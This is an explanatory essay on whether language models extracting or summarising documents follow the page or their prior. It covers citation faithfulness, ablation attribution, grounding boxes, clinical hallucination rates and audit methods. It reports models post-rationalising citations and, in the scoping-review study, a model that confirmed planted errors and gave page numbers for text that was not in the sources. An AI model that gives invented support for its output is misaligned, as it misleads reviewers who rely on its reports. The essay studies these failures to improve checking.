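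Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany, and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the document. Or it may have generated the answer from its training and then found a document that agreed, which they call post-rationalisation. The output is the same in both cases. A model that matches documents to its answers poorly might instead cite one about Berlin's nightlife, and a reader could then notice that the citation doesn't support the answer.

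Some systems add citations only after the answer is finished, by searching for text that matches it. These citations can't show where the answer came from, even when they are accurate. The same is true when software takes a value from an extracted record and highlights the matching string on the invoice.

Wallat and colleagues tested Cohere's Command R+, a model trained to answer from retrieved documents with citations. They gave it real questions, each with five short Wikipedia passages. They then added a phrase that the model had cited a source for, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another passage and asked the question again. The phrase alone gives no information about penguins' sizes, so a citation to that passage suggests that the model was matching words.

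| Passage that received the phrase | How often the model cited it for the phrase |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The study's abstract describes this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations. That is too strong, because the test measured how often the model cited a passage containing a planted phrase, and ordinary passages have no planted phrases. A passage about large penguins that ends with the words "Emperor penguin" might also look like real support. The much lower figure for random passages suggests that the model took a passage's subject into account. Wallat and colleagues tested only one model, and they acknowledge that inserting text might change how it arrives at its answer. Still, the result shows that Command R+ sometimes cited passages that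 could not have been the source of its statements.

They also propose a more direct test, which they did not run. It applies the substitution test to a citation, so if someone changes the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its answer or rely on something else.

For a clerk checking one invoice, support is enough. If the highlighted text is the printed total, 1,010.00, the value is right, wherever the model got it. Origin, meaning where the model got the value, matters for invoices that nobody checks. Suppose a model fills in a supplier's address from memory, and the address is then matched to the same address on the page. The value will be supported on every invoice until the supplier moves, after which the model may still give the old address.

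### Removing passages to find the origin

One way to find out which passages an answer came from is to take them away. *ContextCite* (2024) describes a method that does this without relying on the model's own citations. For a passage s, the effect of removing it is

drop(s) = log p(answer | all passages) − log p(answer | all passages except s)

This drop is the gain from the source, measured for one passage instead of the whole document. In the Berlin example, removing the document that names the capital would probably change almost nothing, because the model would still give "Berlin" a high probability. The citation would be correct, but such a small drop would show that the answer didn't depend on it.

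Removing one passage at a time can mislead when a document repeats itself. Suppose an invoice prints the total at the bottom of the page and again on a payment slip. The model gives 1,010.00 a probability of 0.90 with both copies, 0.88 with only one and 0.001 with neither. Removing either copy alone lowers the natural log of the probability by only 0.02, as if the model had used neither. Removing both lowers it by 6.8.

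ContextCite therefore removes many random combinations of passages and computes, for each combination, the probability that the language model would give its original answer. It then fits a linear model that predicts this probability, on a logarithmic scale, from which passages were present. Each passage's score is its weight in the linear model, and a penalty pushes the weights of unimportant passages towards zero. The two copies of the total would share the credit. Even with only 32 combinations, removing the passages that ContextCite scored highest lowered the probability of the answer more than removing those scored highest by the other methods in the study.

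The scores measure what influenced the answer, not what supports it. If a model misreads a printed total of 1,010.00 as 1,810.00, the printed total will probably still get the highest score. A user also has to read the passage to check the value.

### Page numbers for text that was not there

A model can also cite a passage that doesn't exist. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues, July 2025) reports this happening when a model checked data that a person had extracted into a table. The data came from papers in a scoping review, a broad survey of the literature, about health objectives in urban planning. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet ten of the sources and the part of the table that covered them, and asked it to find errors.

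For the original table, the model's output described the extraction as accurate and suggested small changes. The person who had done the extraction judged 4 of 15 suggestions about citation details and 8 of 38 about key findings to be potentially useful. When the researchers then planted 39 errors in the table and prompted the model to compare it carefully with the sources, the model found 2 of them.

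- Every publication date was wrong. The model noticed one of the ten.
- Seven sources had the wrong type of policy objective. It confirmed all seven.
- The researchers had swapped the contents of two columns, and had also swapped rows, so that findings appeared under the wrong heading or the wrong paper. It noticed neither and gave page numbers for the misplaced text.
- Four cells contained random sentences. It identified one as unrelated to the source. It accepted the other three and gave page numbers for two of them.

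The random sentences were not in the papers, so those two page numbers must have been invented. The text in the swapped columns did come from the right paper, and some of its page numbers may have been accurate, but it answered a different question. A page number can at best show that the words are in the document, so the reader still has to check that they answer the question.

The study used a model from 2024, only ten sources and deliberately simple prompts, with five papers in each batch. A newer model that checked one cell at a time might do much better. But the test took little work to set up, and anyone who plans to use one model to check another's records can first plant a few errors in them and count how many the checking model finds.

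### Pointing to the place on the page

Extraction services often draw a box around the text a value came from. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues at LlamaIndex scored these boxes as well as the values. For page-level grounding, a system has to return the right value and the right page. For word-level grounding, it also has to return a box that overlaps the correct one, and the overlap must be at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

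| System | Page-level F1 | Word-level F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 84.9% | 46.4% |
| Reducto Deep Extract | 71.7% | 43.3% |
| Extend Max Context | 48.9% | 25.1% |
| Datalab | 48.5% | 2.0% |
| General models and coding agents | 0% | 0% |

A zero means only that the system returns no locations by default. LlamaIndex makes the product in the first row, so there is the same reason to be cautious about the order as about the company's accuracy ranking.

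The word-level scores probably understate how useful the boxes are. Suppose "Jonhson Tools Ltd" fills a space 60 mm wide and 4 mm high, and a system draws a box around it that is 60 mm by 9 mm. The overlap is 240 ÷ 540, or 0.44, and the system gets no credit, though a clerk would find the name at once. The page-level scores can overstate how useful a citation is. The example invoice has only one page, so naming the right page doesn't show where the system found the value.

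Neither score measures origin. A service could take a value from memory, search the page for it and draw a perfect box.

### Training models to copy more

If a model quotes its source word for word, a program can find the quotation in the source, and the model has fewer chances to introduce errors by paraphrasing. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, trained models to do this. They first looked at six models' answers to 839 questions about supplied texts, in which people had already marked the hallucinations. Models that copied more tended to hallucinate less, though six models are too few to establish much.

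They measured copying in two ways. Coverage is the share of the answer's tokens that belong to copied fragments, and density gives extra weight to long fragments:

coverage = Σ(fragment length) ÷ answer length

density = Σ(fragment length)² ÷ answer length

A ten-token answer with copied fragments of six and two tokens has a coverage of 0.8 and a density of 4.0. If the eight copied tokens were scattered single words, coverage would still be 0.8, but density would fall to 0.8.

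Long and colleagues prompted models to write two kinds of answers to the same questions, ordinary ones and ones made largely of copied sentences. After filtering and ranking the answers, they trained models to prefer the copied versions, using only 365 questions. They then tested the trained models on documents that contradict common knowledge, so that an answer faithful to the document is factually false. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B.

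| Training method | Training examples | Accuracy on FaithEval | Accuracy on ConFiQA, basic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-Paste | 365 | 92.8% | 83.6% |
| Context-DPO | 18,000 | 80.2% | 88.9% |
| Canoe | 10,000 | 71.4% | 64.3% |
| ParamMute | 32,580 | 68.5% | 74.4% |

Copy-Paste leads on FaithEval partly because 241 of its 365 training questions came from that benchmark, although the researchers left those questions out of the test. Context-DPO had the same advantage on ConFiQA. The fairest comparison is between Copy-Paste, Canoe and ParamMute on ConFiQA, because none of the three was trained on it. Copy-Paste scored 9 points higher than the better of the other two, with about a hundredth of the training examples.

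To see what the training had changed, Long and colleagues ran the models with and without the document and compared the likely tokens at each step of the written reasoning. They counted tokens that appeared in the document as knowledge from the context, and tokens that the model preferred without the document as parametric knowledge. The trained models represented the document much as before, but their confidence in parametric knowledge had changed. Long and colleagues conclude that the training made the models rely more on the document by changing how much they relied on memory. This fits the view that source and prior both contribute to an output. The experiment is roughly the reverse of the one by Irawan and colleagues, who strengthened a small model's prior.

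The labels are approximate, since a word can appear in the document and also be what the model would have written anyway. High coverage also doesn't guarantee the right value, since a model that answers a question about 2023 by quoting the 2022 figure has a coverage of 100%.

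## What the distinction changes in deployment

A company that deploys an extraction system has to decide which records a person will check, and that depends on where the errors are. The model that follows the source 80% of the time is therefore right on 99% of all invoices but only 80% of those with an unusual value. On 100,000 invoices it makes 1,000 errors, all among the 5,000 unusual ones.

A random audit would be unlikely to show that the errors are concentrated in unusual invoices. A sample of 200 invoices would contain two errors on average, with a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of containing none. Two errors are too few to show a pattern, and the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate would run from about 0.1% to 3.6%. An auditor who took all 200 from the unusual invoices would find about 40 errors.

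The unusual documents are often the ones that matter. A fraudster imitating a known supplier may change one letter of the name or give a new bank account. A lawyer reviewing contracts looks for clauses that depart from the standard wording, and a pharmacist needs to notice a dose that is ten times too high. If a model replaces these details with the usual ones, the reader won't see them in its output.

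### Why plausible errors get through

A format check catches only format errors, so output can pass it and still contain wrong facts. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Scientific Information Extraction* (Schneider, Maitra and colleagues, 2026) scored three models separately on following instructions and on getting facts right. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the instructions perfectly (1.00) but scored lowest for correctness (0.87). Claude 4.5 Sonnet left out a column, which lowered its instruction score to 0.60, but everything it returned was correct. The test used a single scientific paper, so it only illustrates the point.

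*Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* used small models to summarise reports of operations to remove a blood clot in stroke patients. Errors about the side of the affected vessel accounted for 45% of the hallucinations. Both "left" and "right" are valid entries, so the wrong one doesn't look odd.

An invented reason can be just as hard to notice. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes a summary that attributed an increase in a patient's diabetes medication to "worsening control". According to the record, the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the lower one, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show whether control had worsened. Worsening control is a common reason for raising a dose, so a doctor who did not reopen the record would probably believe the summary.

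*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial that measured how well doctors catch different kinds of error. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to have their discharge documents assembled from templates or drafted by an open-weight model. The analysis covered 117 cases, 58 of them with model drafts. The doctors removed 18 of 22 statements that the chart did not support but caught only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly.

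The numbers are small and come from one hospital, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. An added statement can stand out because the doctor doesn't remember it. To catch a wrongly expanded abbreviation, the doctor has to stop at an ordinary medical phrase and ask whether the abbreviation meant something else in this chart. None of the 117 final records contained a discrepancy that the researchers judged seriously consequential.

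The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so a hospital that counted edits would have concluded that they were reviewing carefully. Yesil instead recommends comparing the unedited drafts with the signed records to see what the reviewers left in.

A value can also be unusual for a model but ordinary for the people who wrote it. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of primary care in Africa, found invented or clinically wrong content in 50 of 1,469 responses. In one, the model read "FGC", which stood for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". The model also flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal in Nairobi, where the altitude is about 1,800 metres. At a clinic like this, the share of documents that are unusual for a model could be far higher than the 5% in the invoice example.

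Fluent drafts may also make reviewers less careful. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports on a pilot with 100 hospital admissions. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI-generated summaries than of the physician-written ones, but senior doctors who read the summaries afterwards found more inaccuracies in the AI-generated ones. The problem is worse when errors are rare. In the example above, a clerk who checks one invoice a minute will come across an error about once every 100 minutes.

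### Hospital summaries that hallucinate "12% of the time"

Reports that an AI tool in hospital records hallucinates 12% of the time come from an August 2026 preprint by Bodanki and colleagues, described in Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026). The study covered 706 summaries of 445 patient encounters at seven hospitals, all written by a tool from Epic, which makes hospital record software. The researchers built an automatic detector that split each summary into single facts and checked them. They developed it on 30 summaries and tested it on another five, where it agreed with doctors on 96.95% of 295 facts. The detector then flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 facts in the remaining 671 summaries.

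The figure is therefore a share of facts, not of summaries or time. A typical summary contained about 60 facts, so the detector flagged about seven in each. Even if every disagreement had been a false alarm, the true rate would still be almost 9%, assuming the detector was as accurate on the other summaries as on the five test summaries. But five summaries are a narrow basis for that assumption, because facts about the same patient tend to be similarly easy or hard to check.

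A study in which people did all the checking found a much lower rate. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of mock consultations with a family doctor, using 18 set-ups. Two doctors checked every sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

| | Sentences checked | Errors | Errors that could change diagnosis or treatment |
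|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations, in the notes | 12,999 | 191 (1.47%) | 84 |
| Omissions, from the transcripts | 49,590 | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 |

The two rates, 1.47% and 11.79%, measure different things. GPT-4 received one short conversation at a time, while the Epic tool had to summarise a whole hospital record. One study counted sentences and the other counted single facts. Everyone who wrote the GPT-4 study worked for Tortus AI, which was developing such notes as a product.

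A rate per sentence can also make errors seem rarer than they are for a patient. The 84 serious hallucinations amount to about one for every five notes. A hallucination was more likely to be serious than an omission, as Asgari and colleagues stress, but omissions were so much more common that they accounted for over three times as many serious errors.

Only some of the hallucinations look like guesses. About 43% were fabrications, and 30% were negations, in which the note negated a relevant fact from the consultation. A model that writes "no chest pain" about a patient who reported chest pain has taken the topic from the source but reversed what the patient said. In *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a study at a Japanese hospital, only 6 of 19 hallucinations were fabrications, but 5 of those 6 were serious.

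### Errors made before the model reads anything

The Epic tool in the August preprint used an average of 5.8% of the available notes. Much of a long record may be repetitive, so leaving out most of it isn't necessarily wrong, but a model can't report a diagnosis from a note it never received. An earlier Epic tool at UC San Diego had a similar constraint. According to *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, it selected only certain types of note and had a combined limit of 8,192 tokens for the input and summary.

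Timing can have the same effect. Epocrates, a medical reference service, describes a pilot in which software drafted hospital summaries overnight. The most common problem was missing information, often events that happened after the software wrote the draft or test results stored outside the clinical notes. Invented content was rare.

File conversion can also change a value before it reaches the model. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) describes a budget spreadsheet in which Excel displays a total of $1,000, but a widely used converter passes on the stored value of 1,000,000. A model can therefore report its input faithfully and still give a figure that never appeared on the screen.

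Ordinary PDFs cause similar trouble. *Performance of two large language models for data extraction in evidence synthesis*, which compared Claude 2 with GPT-4, stresses the importance of accurate PDF parsing. A later study protocol, *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), attributes Claude's better result in that comparison mainly to GPT-4's difficulties with PDFs.

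A substitution test should therefore start from the original file. If a tester changes the total only in the text that the model receives, the output may match the new total perfectly even though the converter still alters real documents.

### People misread too

The case for using these systems depends partly on how well people do the same work. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of extracting data for six systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies. In one, a version of Claude extracted the data and a person verified it, while in the other, people did all the work. The comparison covered 9,341 values from 63 studies.

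| | Claude, verified by a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The AI-assisted method also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Missed values were the most common error in both groups. Because a person checked Claude's work, the 91.0% figure is weak evidence of how accurate its output would have been without that check. The models also date from 2023 and 2024.

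Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, compared the output of two tools working alone with data that two people had extracted from 30 articles. Elicit, a research assistant built on language models, had 92% precision and 92% recall, and ChatGPT had 91% precision and 89% recall. For meta-analysis data, however, *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) reports high precision but poor recall for every model tested. Prompts written for the task raised recall by up to 15%.

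Doctors' notes also contain invented information. When Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from the same kind of transcripts, the notes contained slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4's but fewer omissions. JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, summarises a South Korean study of 50 emergency cases in which reviewers scored notes from 1 to 5. Notes physicians wrote with a model's help scored 4.38 for correctness, against 4.20 for notes they wrote by hand. But the physicians' edits lowered the completeness score of the model's drafts from 4.34 to 4.23, so human review sometimes removes information that belongs in the record.

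Checking all 100,000 invoices at one per minute would take 1,667 hours, about a year's work for one person. Before a company rejects a model for making 1,000 errors, it should find out how many errors its clerks make now.

A company comparing a model with a clerk for entering supplier names should check what kinds of errors each makes, as well as how many. A clerk's typing error, such as "Jonhsom", will probably fail to match any name on the supplier list, so the software can ask for a correction. A model's error may be a plausible name, such as "Johnson", that exactly matches the wrong supplier. Two methods with the same error rate can therefore leave different numbers of errors in the books after the usual checks.

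### What each view recommends

Someone who believes that models only produce plausible text should want conventional OCR, exact comparison with the page and a person to read every document. These checks would catch many of the 1,000 errors, but perhaps not most. If clerks noticed plausible errors as rarely as the doctors noticed wrong expansions, about 730 would remain after a year of checking. The policy also doesn't account for the 4,000 unusual invoices that the model got right.

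Someone who believes that models simply read their input would treat the remaining errors as misreadings that could happen anywhere. They would naturally check the format, recompute the total and audit a random sample. In the example, the audit would show about 99% accuracy, and the company would launch the system without learning that it got one in five unusual invoices wrong.

If reading is a matter of degree, the company should measure before launch how often the model reports unusual values as written, then focus its checking on documents where the value on the page differs from the one the model's prior favors. Reviewing improbable values in the output won't catch the errors in those documents, because when the model follows its prior instead of the page, it outputs a probable value. In the example, reviewers would look at 4,000 odd values, all of them correct, and never see the 1,000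 wrong ones. Finding the wrong ones requires a separate reading of the page.

Every check has a similar gap.

| Check | Error it catches | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the text of the page | An invented purchase-order number | The customer's name in the supplier field |
| Recomputed total | A misread digit in one amount | A printed total that the model changed to fit the line items |
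| Substitution test before launch | A general tendency to prefer usual values | An individual error after launch |
| Explicit null | A value invented because the schema forbade a blank | A value invented although a blank was allowed |
| Second independent extractor | A mistake that only one system makes | A mistake that both make |
| Review of improbable values | A misreading with an odd result, such as a date in 2062 | "Johnson" for "Jonhson" |
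| Conventional OCR | A spelling that the model corrected | A correctly spelled value in the wrong field |

### How the checks work in practice

A substitution test makes much better use of 200 documents than a random audit does. If a tester puts an unusual value into each document and the model reports that value for 160 of them, the company learns that the model follows such values about 80% of the time, give or take 6 points. The test measures only the kinds of oddity the tester included, so testing with swapped letters in names reveals little about how the model handles a changed bank account.

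Checking a model's output by exact match requires a version of the page's text that the model did not write. If the model corrects "Jonhson" to "Johnson" while transcribing the scan, its output will match its own transcript but not the page. Conventional OCR can supply the independent text, even if it is too inaccurate to serve as the record, because it seldom corrects misspellings. When the OCR program outputs "Jonhson" and the model returns "Johnson", a clerk can look at the image.

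The drawback is false alarms. Tesseract misread 0.4% of words on the clean English pages that Lee and colleagues tested. At that rate it would misread about 1.2% of three-word supplier names, or 1,200 in 100,000 invoices. With the 1,000 real errors, the clerk would have about 2,200 records to check, which would take 37 hours at one a minute. On poorer scans, where Tesseract might get 1% of characters wrong, it would misread about 16% of names as long as "Jonhson Tools Ltd", causing some 16,000 false alarms. The method also doesn't work for normalised values such as dates and medical codes.

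Recomputing an invoice's total is a quick and exact check, but a person should review any mismatch, because the total on the example invoice fails the check even when the model copies it correctly.

Telling models to mark missing information appears to help prevent fabrication, although the evidence is thin. Siebers and Frantz (2026), in *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, asked four models 44 questions about one published paper and told them to mark anything that was missing or that they had inferred. Outright fabrications were rare, and the models presented those that occurred as inferences.

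Asgari and colleagues revised a prompt to allow the status "unknown". Across 25 notes, serious hallucinations fell from four to one and serious omissions from 24 to 10. But the revision also added new style rules, and the older prompt had already told the model to write "not mentioned" where appropriate, so the new option may not have caused the improvement. When they instead had the model extract a list of facts and then write the note from it, there were 25 serious hallucinations, compared with four for the older prompt, so adding a step doesn't necessarily make the output more reliable.

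A second extractor works best when its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro separately on eight studies of repeat knee-ligament surgery in young patients to extract 48 fields from each, at a total cost of $3.22.

| Result | Fields |
|---|---|
| Both models fully right | 315 |
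| One model fully right | 24 |
| Neither model fully right | 45 |
| Total | 384 |

According to the study's abstract, at least one model was fully right in 365 fields (95.1%), but the study's detailed counts, which this table combines, give 339 (88.3%).

GPT-5.2 fell short in 56 of the 384 fields and Gemini in 58. If their failures had been unrelated, both would have fallen short in about 8 fields (56 × 58 ÷ 384), but they did so in 45. The study counts the two as agreeing in 342 fields, but both were right in only 315 of these, so a program that flagged only disagreements would have passed incomplete answers in the other 27.

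Part of the overlap comes from strict marking, since an answer that gave a count without its percentage was marked only partly correct. Some fields were presumably also hard for any reader. But models trained on similar text may also share a prior, so two models can both output "Johnson" because their training makes it likely. A conventional OCR program is a better second check on spelling because its errors have different causes.

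The second extractor also has to work without seeing the first one's answers. Otherwise, their agreement is no longer independent evidence, whether or not seeing the answers improves accuracy. When Schneider and colleagues showed their three models one another's extractions and invited revisions, Gemini corrected its factual errors, but its score for following instructions fell from 1.00 to 0.60.

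Researchers can overlook shared errors too. In the protocol for comparing Claude Sonnet 4.6 with human extractors on 100 clinical trials, an expert will judge only the values on which the two methods disagree, so the error count will leave out any mistake that both methods make.

### Responsibility for accuracy

Medical-device rules may not fit this use well. EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization* reports on a viewpoint published in the medical journal JAMA a little over a year after ChatGPT's release. The viewpoint argued that the US Food and Drug Administration's safeguards at the time did not clearly cover the risks of using language models to summarise patients' records. It addressed summaries rather than the extraction of single values.

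Systematic reviewers have more specific standards. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* explains that Cochrane, which sets methods for medical reviews, requires two reviewers to extract outcome data independently. When time or money is short, some reviews have one person extract the data and another verify it. In a joint statement, Cochrane and three other research bodies hold researchers responsible for their final output and ask them to report their use of AI.

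When a model replaces one of the two people in double extraction, how much protection remains depends on how the other person works. A reviewer who extracts the value from the article without seeing the model's answer can catch a plausible error. One who reads the model's answer first and then looks for support is in much the same position as the doctors who signed the discharge documents. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* proposes three levels of automation, chosen by the complexity of the data and the harm an error could do. For an invoice, that could mean posting the currency automatically while a clerk reads the bank account from the page.
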